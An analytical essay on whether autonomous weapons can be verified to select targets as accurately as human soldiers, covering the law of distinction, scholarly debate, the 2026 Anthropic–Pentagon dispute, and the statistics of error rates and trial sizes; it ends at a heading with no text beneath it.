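# Can it be verified that autonomous weapons choose targets as well as humans do?

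## The performance objection to autonomous weapons and what would answer it

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person decides to switch it on and where to send it, but nobody chooses the particular tank or radar that it hits. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), a humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, the weapon carries a "target profile", a set of technical indicators that represent a type of target, and fires when its sensors detect something that matches it. So the user doesn't know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike.

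Autonomous weapons are decades old. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles that have got past the other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it was first installed on a ship in 1980, and it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and shoots at targets on its own. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the signals that enemy radars give off. Loitering munitions circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Many of them need a human operator to approve the strike, which puts them outside the definition, but the Israeli Harpy does not. According to Noel Sharkey's *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the Harpy detects a radar signal, checks it against a database of friendly radars, and dives on the source if it finds no match. This process cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from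 one on the roof of a school.

Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, ships and radars. They have usually run them in autonomous mode only for short periods, in areas kept clear of civilians, with an operator watching who can step in. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, except landmines. Much of the argument is about what happens as those limits loosen.

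The rule most at stake is distinction, which under the law of war allows attackers to target only combatants and military objects. It protects civilians as well as enemy soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered, are prisoners, or are too badly hurt to defend themselves. Wood (2025) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that an attack on a military target can be lawful even when the attacker knows that civilians nearby will die, provided the attacker has done what is feasible to reduce the harm and the harm is not excessive for the military gain. A count of civilian deaths therefore doesn't measure how often a weapon or a soldier chose the wrong target.

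Choosing the right target can take several steps. In *Beyond the Ban*, Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller give the example of an attacker who spots a parked civilian truck, loaded with building supplies, in an area where enemy forces are operating. To leave it alone for the right reasons, the attacker has to recognize that it is a vehicle and not a gun emplacement, a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies and not ammunition. The last step looks much harder than the first, since the same truck with ammunition in the back would be a lawful target.

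### The objection and Arkin's reply

The performance objection holds that autonomous weapons make more or worse targeting errors than humans do. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which argues for a ban, contains a well-known version. It predicts that the weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful from unlawful targets. Telling a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier partly means reading intentions from tone of voice, facial expression or posture. According to the argument, people can do this because they identify with other people, while a machine has only what its programmers put in beforehand.

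Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, makes the case on technical grounds. Cameras, lasers and infrared sensors may reveal that something is a human being, but not much else. Programmers also lack a definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, because the relevant treaty defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Even with excellent sensors, a machine would still lack common sense and an understanding of what is happening on the battlefield. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, meaning that no practical amount of computing could achieve it.

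Parts of this objection are weaker now. Sharkey allowed that machines might achieve limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. Thirteen years later, Wood wrote that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform and recognise people laying down their arms and raising their hands. The point about definitions is also weaker, since a system that learns from labelled examples doesn't need a written definition of a civilian (though the people who label the examples still need some idea of one). Wood also disputes that the law requires anyone to read minds. A soldier who wants to surrender has to express that intention clearly, and the attacker has to respond to the expression. That seems a good answer for surrender between uniformed armies, but it helps much less where fighters dress like everyone else, which is the case that both Human Rights Watch and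 Sharkey stress.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, accepts that autonomous weapons will make mistakes. He argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that they need not be perfectly ethical in battle, only better than human soldiers, and gives several reasons to expect that they could one day meet this standard. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It can combine information from more sensors, and do so faster. It also need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Trabucco and Heller add that soldiers also suffer from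 fatigue, noise and heat. Lack of sleep in particular slows their reactions and dulls their visual attention.

Arkin relies on a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General, which surveyed American troops in Iraq, for evidence about soldiers. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking people without need, and 17 per cent thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating someone, which supports the idea that anger makes soldiers behave worse. But the survey did not measure how often soldiers picked the wrong target, so it provides no human error rate to compare with a machine's.

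Trabucco and Heller give more relevant figures. They report that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war, and that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War. Both figures are shares of bad outcomes, and the Gulf War share is high partly because other causes destroyed only eight vehicles. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many times troops correctly identified what they saw, which neither figure includes.

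Human Rights Watch agrees with Arkin that robots would feel no fear or anger, but replies that they would feel no compassion either, and that a reluctance to kill protects civilians and wounded soldiers. If so, removing emotion prevents some errors and adds others, and it isn't obvious without evidence which effect is larger. Arkin had also proposed software that would check each attack against the laws of war. Sharkey's more basic objection is that this software depends entirely on other systems, not yet built, to identify people and objects. On its own, it couldn't distinguish a baby from a wounded soldier. Arkin includes better algorithms for separating combatants from noncombatants in his own list of "daunting problems", so he and Sharkey agree about what is missing but disagree about whether anyone will be able to build it.

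The ICRC objects to comparing humans with machines, because humans use both ordinary and autonomous weapons. It would instead compare people using ordinary weapons against targets they choose with people using autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. This correction is useful because the result depends partly on the commander who, for example, sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded street. Someone could still, in principle, count the errors in both sets of attacks. The ICRC expects the attacks with autonomous weapons to do worse, because their users know less about what they will hit.

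### A condition that someone has to check

In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow defends the objection that letting a weapon choose whom to kill fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. This is an in-principle objection, so a flawless targeting record would not answer it.

The performance objection depends on facts that could change. Sharkey concedes in a footnote that some unforeseen development could overturn his scepticism. Many people who make this objection also object on principle. Human Rights Watch, for example, writes that no technical improvement can cure the wrong of handing a life-and-death decision to a machine, so a good test result would not end its opposition. But anyone who objects only to the machine's errors is in effect committed to dropping the objection once the machine is good enough.

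A promise like that isn't worth much unless someone can tell when the condition is met. Otherwise the objector can refuse forever while sounding open to persuasion, and the manufacturer can announce that its weapon has met the condition when nobody can contradict it.

The condition can be called parity, meaning that the machine's rate of targeting errors is no higher than that of humans doing the same task in the same conditions. This is a slightly lower bar than Arkin's, since a machine that only equals soldiers passes. It matters that the task and conditions are the same. The philosopher Don Howard, in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, contrasts the British Brimstone missile with an imaginary robot sentry at a checkpoint. In its autonomous mode, the Brimstone only needs to distinguish kinds of vehicle, such as battle tanks and passenger cars, within a set area. The sentry would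 have to judge people, so parity at the missile's task would be no evidence of parity at the sentry's.

Verification means producing evidence good enough for an informed outsider to accept a stated performance claim at a stated level of confidence. An outsider has to judge the evidence because the people who built or bought the weapon have a motive to believe it works. Any test covers a limited number of cases, so a poor weapon can pass by chance, which is why the level of confidence must be stated.

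The debate conflates three questions: whether the machine is as good as the humans, whether anyone can know that it is, and who has to show it. Sharkey writes that "we cannot rely on machines ever having" a soldier's ability to apply distinction, and that no research suggests otherwise. This is a claim about the state of the evidence, and it assumes the other side must supply that evidence. Howard replies, correctly, that what is technically feasible is an empirical matter for further research, but his reply is about what machines can do. Both could be right. A weapon might already have reached parity at some narrow task without anyone having the evidence to prove it, and how long a state should wait for that evidence depends on who bears the burden of proof.

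Trabucco and Heller found much argument about whether machines are as good as soldiers, but almost no measurement. Writers considered only current technology when discussing machines and overlooked what psychologists know about decisions under stress when discussing soldiers. Systematic comparison of the two was "entirely non-existent". Trabucco and Heller propose a research programme. For each rule of law, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires, measure how well machines and soldiers do each one now, estimate how far each could improve, and map the situations in which one should outperform the other. For the parked truck, they would measure how often a tired gunner gets each of the four steps right, and how often the software does. Trabucco and Heller expect machines to outperform soldiers in at least some situations eventually, but they offer this as a reason to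 do the research and don't claim to have shown it.

### Anthropic's refusal

The performance objection arose in a 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of War (the Pentagon). Anthropic had been supplying its models to the department, which wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive explained why on 26 February (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

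Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, responded by accusing Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the order blocks the punishment but leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from someone else. A narrower case was still before the federal appeals court in Washington at the end of August, according to the Associated Press in Fortune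 (2026).

Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons rests mainly on the present reliability of AI. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models, such as Claude, so the claim doesn't cover a radar-guided gun like the Phalanx. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. His objection is therefore almost entirely contingent on current performance. In a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, he based the weapons exception on reliability and the surveillance exception on fundamental rights.

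Amodei gave a second reason for the weapons exception. He wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day, and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today". This too could change. But the objection concerns the controls around the weapon as well as the model inside it, so a good score on a targeting test would not be enough to answer it.

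Amodei did not say how anyone would know that the time had come. A standing US directive on autonomy in weapons requires testing, but he neither cites it nor proposes a test or an error rate of his own. The mention of professional troops suggests that the standard is human performance, while the warning that current models would endanger soldiers and civilians could point to an absolute level of safety, which might be higher or lower than human performance. A Pentagon official who wanted to answer the objection with evidence would first have to guess which standard Anthropic meant.

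## Stating the parity claim in a form that can be tested

Agreeing that human performance is the standard doesn't settle what to measure. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends his prediction that fighting with machines will eventually be more humane than fighting with soldiers. One of his critics, the legal researcher Marta Bo, calls the superior accuracy of autonomous weapons "a dubious proposition". Both could be right, since he is predicting the future and she is describing the present. To settle such a dispute with a trial, the two sides would have to agree on which errors to count and what to divide the count by. They would also have to agree on the targets, the operating conditions, the weapon's users and the humans to compare them with.

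### Which errors to count

An autonomous weapon can err by attacking someone or something that is not a lawful target (a mistaken attack) or by failing to recognise a lawful target (a missed target). Sensitivity is the share of lawful targets that the system marks as targets, and specificity is the share of everyone and everything else that it leaves alone. Specificity matters more to the performance objection, which is mainly about mistaken attacks, but sensitivity also matters because a missed target can kill the people the weapon was there to protect.

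Recognition software typically scores how well an object matches the target profile, and someone chooses the minimum score at which the weapon fires. Raising that minimum reduces mistaken attacks but increases missed targets. A weapon that never fired would make no mistaken attacks but miss every target, so a tester has to measure both errors at the same setting.

The result also depends on whether the tester counts mistaken attacks or civilian deaths. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would identify the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them, but it would also shoot three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as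 a pistol. The bomb makes no mistaken attacks because it doesn't select anybody, so a test that counts mistaken attacks would favour it even though it kills more civilians.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation, emphasises outcomes. It argues that autonomous weapons should avoid inadvertent casualties, just as self-driving cars should reduce crashes and not merely follow the rules. That emphasis seems right for a commander choosing between a bomb and a drone, but a death count doesn't show how often a weapon chose the wrong target, so a tester would do better to report both figures.

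A test of the claim also needs to separate aiming errors from errors in choosing targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) traces a weapon's performance to its target profile, its sensors, the technology that triggers the strike, and the accuracy of the strike. If the software correctly selects a tank but the missile hits a farmhouse, that is an aiming error.

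### Why one accuracy figure says little

Suppose a system has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and attacks everyone it marks as a target. It scans 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets. It marks 95 of those 100, along with 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Only about 16% of the 590 people it attacks are lawful targets.

If half the people are lawful targets, the same system marks 4,750 lawful targets and 250 other people, so 95% of those it marks are lawful targets.

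| Lawful targets among people seen | Specificity | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Share of marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |

The general formula, where p is the share of lawful targets among the people the system sees, is:

share of marks that are correct = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

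When p is small, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Raising specificity to 99.9% lifts the 16% to about 91%, whereas perfect sensitivity would lift it only to about 17%. A low p is realistic for many wars. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog describes modern conflict as full of fighters without uniforms who hide among civilians. But p might be close to 1 in an enemy trench.

The mix can even decide who wins the comparison. Imagine soldiers with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Where half the people are lawful targets, the soldiers judge 89.5% of people correctly and the machine 95%. Where one in 100 is, the soldiers get 98.8% right and the machine still gets 95%. Neither has improved or got worse. (In that second place, a system that marked nobody would be 99% accurate.)

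The choice of denominator matters as well. When one in 100 of the people the machine sees is a lawful target, 84% of its attacks are mistaken, but it wrongly attacks only 5% of the protected people it sees. Neither figure reflects how many people the machine sees. Suppose a better machine wrongly attacks one in 1,000 of the civilians it sees, and a patrol wrongly attacks one in 100. If the machine sees 1,000 civilians an hour and the patrol sees 50, the machine makes one mistaken attack an hour, twice the patrol's rate, even though it is ten times less likely to attack each civilian it sees.

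The rate per protected person seems the fairest basis for parity, since it doesn't change just because there are more fighters or more people to assess. People living where the weapon is used would also have good reason to want the hourly rate.

The law sets no pass mark either. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares how certain different states require an attacker to be. Norway's military manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", while Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". Without other evidence, a target identification that is right 16% of the time would fail the Norwegian rule, and one that is right 91% of the time would pass. It is unclear whether 91% amounts to reasonable certainty. Sari, a professor of international law,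 thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the risk from a misidentification.

### The weapon, its user and the setting

Specificity varies with the setting. Wood's drone, for example, would do better in an office where nobody carried a mop. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, uses a rifle to make the general point. Even if reliability means only how seldom it jams, a rifle that works well in a laboratory may jam more often in a swamp, and more often still in a sandy desert. A trained marine who keeps clearing sand from the breech will get better results than a novice. So it makes little sense to call a rifle reliable without specifying the task, the place and the user.

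An autonomous weapon also depends on the people who maintain it, load it and deal with enemy jamming. Wood concludes that the proper comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones.

Wood offers this as an answer to critics who say that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. It does refute their objection as a general claim, since a weapon that fails in a town may work well at sea. But it also means that a manufacturer can claim only that its weapon matches soldiers at a given task, in a given setting, with given users. Five types of target, four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two levels of crew training already make 120 combinations, each with its own claim to verify.

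There are two ways to reduce that number. An army can restrict the weapon to a few combinations, as navies do when they use a gun like the Phalanx only against incoming missiles. Or testers can use results from one combination to predict performance in similar ones. This works for a rifle because engineers understand what sand does to the mechanism, but it is riskier for image recognition. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), such systems have no understanding of meaning or context and so make mistakes that a human never would. A tester who doesn't know what confuses the software can't easily tell which conditions count as similar.

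Wood's argument also leaves a loophole. Anti-radiation missiles generally home in on the strongest radio source in their search area, civilian or military. If someone fires one where both are present and it hits the civilian source, Wood blames the negligent user and denies that the missile was unreliable. This is a reasonable judgement about blame, but scoring a test this way would ruin the comparison, because the manufacturer could explain away almost every failure as misuse. If the test compares people using different weapons, it should count their bad decisions on both sides. The tester should fix the permitted conditions beforehand and count every mistaken attack within them, whoever caused it.

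The humans in the comparison need describing just as carefully. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Humans in Military Decision-Making* points out that people already depend on AI systems in many military decisions. According to the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock criticise setting humans against machines, arguing that the usual measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations and that researchers should study how people and machines work together. This is a good reason to compare teams of people and machines, but testing parity still requires a comparison. A weapon might match soldiers with binoculars and still do worse than soldiers whose software highlights vehicles for them.

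With these choices made, a claim might be that when crews with four weeks' training use this weapon against self-propelled guns, by day, in open farmland with civilian traffic, it attacks no more civilian vehicles per thousand in view than equally trained crews with guided missiles do. That claim could be tested, but it is much narrower than "as accurate as a human".

### Reliability and predictability

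A weapon can work as its designers intended and still hit the wrong person, so the ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how consistently a weapon works as intended, from predictability. Predictability can mean knowing the process by which the weapon works (the narrow sense) or knowing what will happen when someone uses it in particular circumstances (the broad sense).

A landmine may explode every time something heavy enough presses on it. That makes it reliable, and predictable in the narrow sense, but nobody knows whether a soldier or a child will step on it. The ICRC makes the same point about a loitering weapon that always detects and dives on a certain type of radar signal. Its user doesn't know which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby.

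Wood holds that a weapon must be predictable to count as reliable. The ICRC differs, largely because it means reliable at a function, while Wood means reliable for a user's purpose. Testers should score what the weapon hits, since a landmine could pass a test of whether it goes off regardless of who set it off.

Even if an autonomous weapon scores well on outcomes, part of the ICRC's concern remains. A commander who knows that one attack in 200 is mistaken still doesn't know whether a given attack will be, or what it will hit. Commanders can't predict soldiers' mistakes either, but a commander who picks the target at least knows what the soldiers are meant to attack.

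### Knowing the right answer

To count errors, a tester needs to know what each target really was (the ground truth) from evidence independent of the system under test. This is easy for vehicles on a test range, because the testers parked them there. It is harder when an object's status depends on its use. The ICRC says that if an army borrows a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a lawful target only while that use lasts. Two photographs of the vehicle taken an hour apart could therefore need different labels.

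People are even harder to label. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and loses protection from attack for as long as that participation lasts. One who steals them for personal gain stays protected, though a camera might record exactly the same theft. Surrender also has no single agreed signal. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk, so a French and a Canadian officer could label the same film differently. A soldier's status can also change within seconds, so each label needs to include a time as well as a status.

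*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that lookouts, people who phone in mortar strikes and people who carry supplies to combat units may all be directly participating in hostilities without looking like it. Wood proposes that the machine treat everyone as a civilian unless it sees, for instance, a person pointing a weapon at friendly troops. This rule makes testing much easier, because actors can point replica rifles and the tester knows which of them did. But the test then measures how well the machine recognises armed threats rather than lawful targets. The machine will always treat the lookout as a civilian, and the human comparison group has to follow the same rule.

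Sari's account of target verification helps to show where such errors enter. Target verification here means checking a single target before an attack, not assessing a weapon's overall performance. Sari divides it into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the check. With a weapon like the Harpy, people do the legal task in advance by deciding which radars count as hostile. The machine does all or part of the rest, and recognises its targets by the hostile signal that defines them.

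Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. Such a weapon would identify targets by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. It might correctly recognise the shape of a tank but attack one in a museum yard, which would count as a success in a test that scored only shape recognition.

Proxies can also introduce errors into the labels used to test a system. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites reporting that regularly changing one's phone number can count, along with other indicators, towards labelling someone in Gaza a combatant. If testers treated such labels as correct, a system that had learned the same assumption would score well however many civilians it marked as combatants.

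The tester should score each decision against the facts and leave to the courts the question of what a reasonable attacker could have known. The law judges people by that standard. Wood explains that an infantryman clearing a trench must recognise wounded enemies whom a pilot overhead could not be expected to notice. In a comparison of weapons, however, the same standard would reward bad sensors, because fewer errors would be counted against a weapon that detected less.

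Testers have no comparable facts for scoring judgements of proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. Wood calls putting precise values on harms and gains "notoriously contentious", and the ICRC notes that states disagree about whether to weigh the military advantage of each strike or of the attack as a whole. A panel of military lawyers could grade a machine's judgements, but the result would measure only agreement with the panel. Sari describes a more testable arrangement, in which the weapon breaks off an attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. Testers can check whether it does, though a weapon that breaks off so readily would be much less useful.

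### Better, or not much worse

No trial can show that two error rates are exactly equal, because every measurement has some uncertainty. Finding no difference is not enough either, because a very small trial will rarely detect one even if it exists. The tester must instead try to show either that the machine's error rate is lower than the human rate (a superiority trial) or that it is not higher by more than a margin fixed in advance (a non-inferiority trial).

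Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 2 in every 100 civilian vehicles they see, and the margin is 0.5 per 100. (The real human figure is hard to find because records are lacking.) The machine's rate must then be shown to be below 2.5. If the trial puts its rate at 2.1, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 2.4, it passes the non-inferiority test but hasn't shown superiority. If the rate is still 2.1 but the range is 1.5 to 2.7, it fails both tests. The width of the range depends largely on the number of trials.

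A margin of half a percentage point allows 50 extra mistaken attacks per 10,000 civilian vehicles, and whoever sets the margin accepts those attacks in return for some other benefit. On Sari's reading of the law, people must check a target if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine can, other things being equal. Other things may not be equal if, for instance, waiting for a person would lose most of the military advantage, so preserving that advantage might be the benefit. On that view, a margin above zero needs a justification, and one that holds for missile defence may not hold for a checkpoint.

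Arkin's standard, that machines should do better than soldiers, calls for a superiority trial. Strict parity, which requires that the weapon be no worse than soldiers and allows no margin, calls for the same test, because the trial must still show that the machine's error rate is below the human one. A manufacturer that finds this unfair has to state openly how much worse than soldiers its weapon should be allowed to be.

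Each new weapon also has to be compared with soldiers rather than with the previous weapon. If it only had to come within half a percentage point of the previous weapon, five generations could all pass while the error rate rose from 2 in 100 to 4.5 in 100.

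## How many trials a proof of parity needs

Suppose a tester wants to show that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 100 of the civilian vehicles it encounters. Watching it attack none of fifty civilian vehicles isn't enough, because a weapon that wrongly attacked exactly 1 in 100 would also attack none of the fifty about 60% of the time. The tester needs to run enough vehicles past the weapon that one with that error rate would almost certainly attack at least one.

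### Runs without a mistake

If a weapon errs in a share p of trials, it gets any one trial right with probability 1 − p. It gets n trials in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n, as long as the trials are independent of each other. Testers commonly choose n so that a weapon with error rate p would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For an error rate of 1%, n is 299. If a weapon completes 299 trials without a mistake, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

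Medical researchers use the same formula to plan small safety studies. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the treatment has brought the rate below 31%. For 95% confidence, a shortcut called the "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3 ÷ n when n trials produce no errors. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used it to calculate that 1,250 patients without liver problems would put the true rate of such problems below 2.4 per 1,000.

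| Claim: error rate below | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

"95% confidence" means that a weapon right at the limit would pass 5% of the time, not that a weapon that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If every weapon that manufacturers submitted were right at the limit, 1 in 20 would still pass, and every pass would be a mistake. A manufacturer could also repeat the test until one run came out clean. With a weapon right at the limit, it would have about an even chance of success within 14 attempts, so an outsider needs to know about the failed runs as well.

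The test would also often fail weapons that meet the standard. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would complete 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time. Even a weapon with an error rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. A manufacturer with such a weapon would therefore do better to agree in advance on a longer test that allows a few errors.

Someone also has to look for the mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever a study reports none. A weapon can quickly build up a long record with no recorded mistakes if nobody checks what it locked on to.

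### Measuring the soldiers too

Testers can use a run of trials without errors to compare the weapon's error rate with a fixed limit. To prove parity, they also have to measure the error rate of soldiers, which is mostly unknown.

Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 5% of civilian vehicles and the machine 4%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, where none exists. The number of trials for each side is approximately:

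n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false findings and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 4% and 5%, the test needs roughly 6,700 trials for the machine and another 6,700 for the soldiers.

| Soldiers' error rate | Machine's error rate | Trials for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | about 6,700 |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |
| 5% | 1% | about 280 |
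| 0.5% | 0.4% | about 70,000 |

The difference between the rates is squared in the formula's denominator, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. A few weeks of trials on a range can prove that a machine is far better than soldiers. But no number of trials can prove strict parity for a machine that exactly equals them, because a test that allows no margin would pass it only by luck.

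The soldiers' 6,700 trials are harder to run than the software's. Software can work through recorded scenes overnight, while soldiers get tired and bored. Soldiers also know that nobody on a range will shoot at them, and Arkin's case for machines rests partly on what fear does to soldiers. A range may therefore make soldiers look better than they are in battle.

Testers can run fewer trials if they show the machine and the soldiers the same recorded scenes, because only the scenes on which they disagree help to show which makes fewer errors. If half of the machine's errors fell on scenes that the soldiers also got wrong, about 3,900 scenes would be enough to tell a 4% error rate from a 5% one. All of these trials use civilian vehicles, so they measure only mistaken attacks. To compare how often each misses a lawful target, testers need another set of trials that uses lawful targets.

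### Every setting needs its own trials

The earlier example had 120 combinations of target, terrain, weather and crew training. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1% in each combination would take 35,880 trials in total, all without error. Distinguishing a 4% error rate from a 5% one in each combination would take about 1.6 million trials, counting both the weapons' and the humans'.

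The tester could instead spread 299 trials evenly over all 120 combinations and make one claim about the average, but each combination would then get only two or three trials. A weapon might be perfect in every combination except one, erring half the time on one type of vehicle in a snowy forest with a novice crew. It would have a 12% to 25% chance of making no mistakes in its two or three trials there. The claim about the average would still be true, since the weapon's overall error rate is about 0.4%, but it would not reflect the risk to people living in a snowy forest.

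If each combination is tested separately, a weapon that performs exactly at the permitted limit in all 120 will pass about six of the tests by luck, and its manufacturer could advertise those six. A stricter test for each combination would prevent this but require even more trials.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced a much harder version of this problem with airliner software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, so testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. They assumed that the chance of failure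 on each input stays constant, and noted that the task gets harder if it doesn't.

Butler and Finelli also examined combining several less reliable programs, which reduces the number of trials needed only if the programs' errors are independent. Suppose a weapon fires only when a camera system and a radar system both identify a target, and each is wrong once in 1,000 times. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million times, and a few thousand trials of each system would be enough to show this. But both might misidentify a civilian truck with a long pipe on its roof, so the tester has to measure how often they fail together, which again takes 3 million trials. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have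 if their errors were independent.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how confident an observer can be that a program will keep running without failure. Assuming the observer knew nothing about the program beforehand and has watched it run without failure for a time t₀, the paper's model gives a probability of t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) that it will run for a further time t without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of another 9,000. An observer with no other evidence would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

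Other kinds of evidence provide only limited assurance. If a company's method has produced ten good systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about a 92% chance that the next will be good, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it won't be. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed way to measure that resemblance. A mathematical proof can show that software meets its specification, but the specification may not match the world. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Navies do something like this when they keep civilians away from ships' automatic guns.

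The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven as its benchmark. If each mile counts as a trial, the faultless-run formula requires 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing with 80% power that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would require 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet more than 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would require 215 billion miles.

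Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and, renamed Waymo, more than 20 million by 2020. But crashes of any kind are far more common than deaths, so a comparable claim about crashes would take only 1.6 million crash-free miles.

These figures are too low because Kalra and Paddock treated the death rate for human drivers as exactly known, when it is an estimate that changes over time. In 1994, for example, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. The problem is worse for weapons because soldiers' error rates are much less well known than drivers' death rates.

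### Is the bar in the right place?

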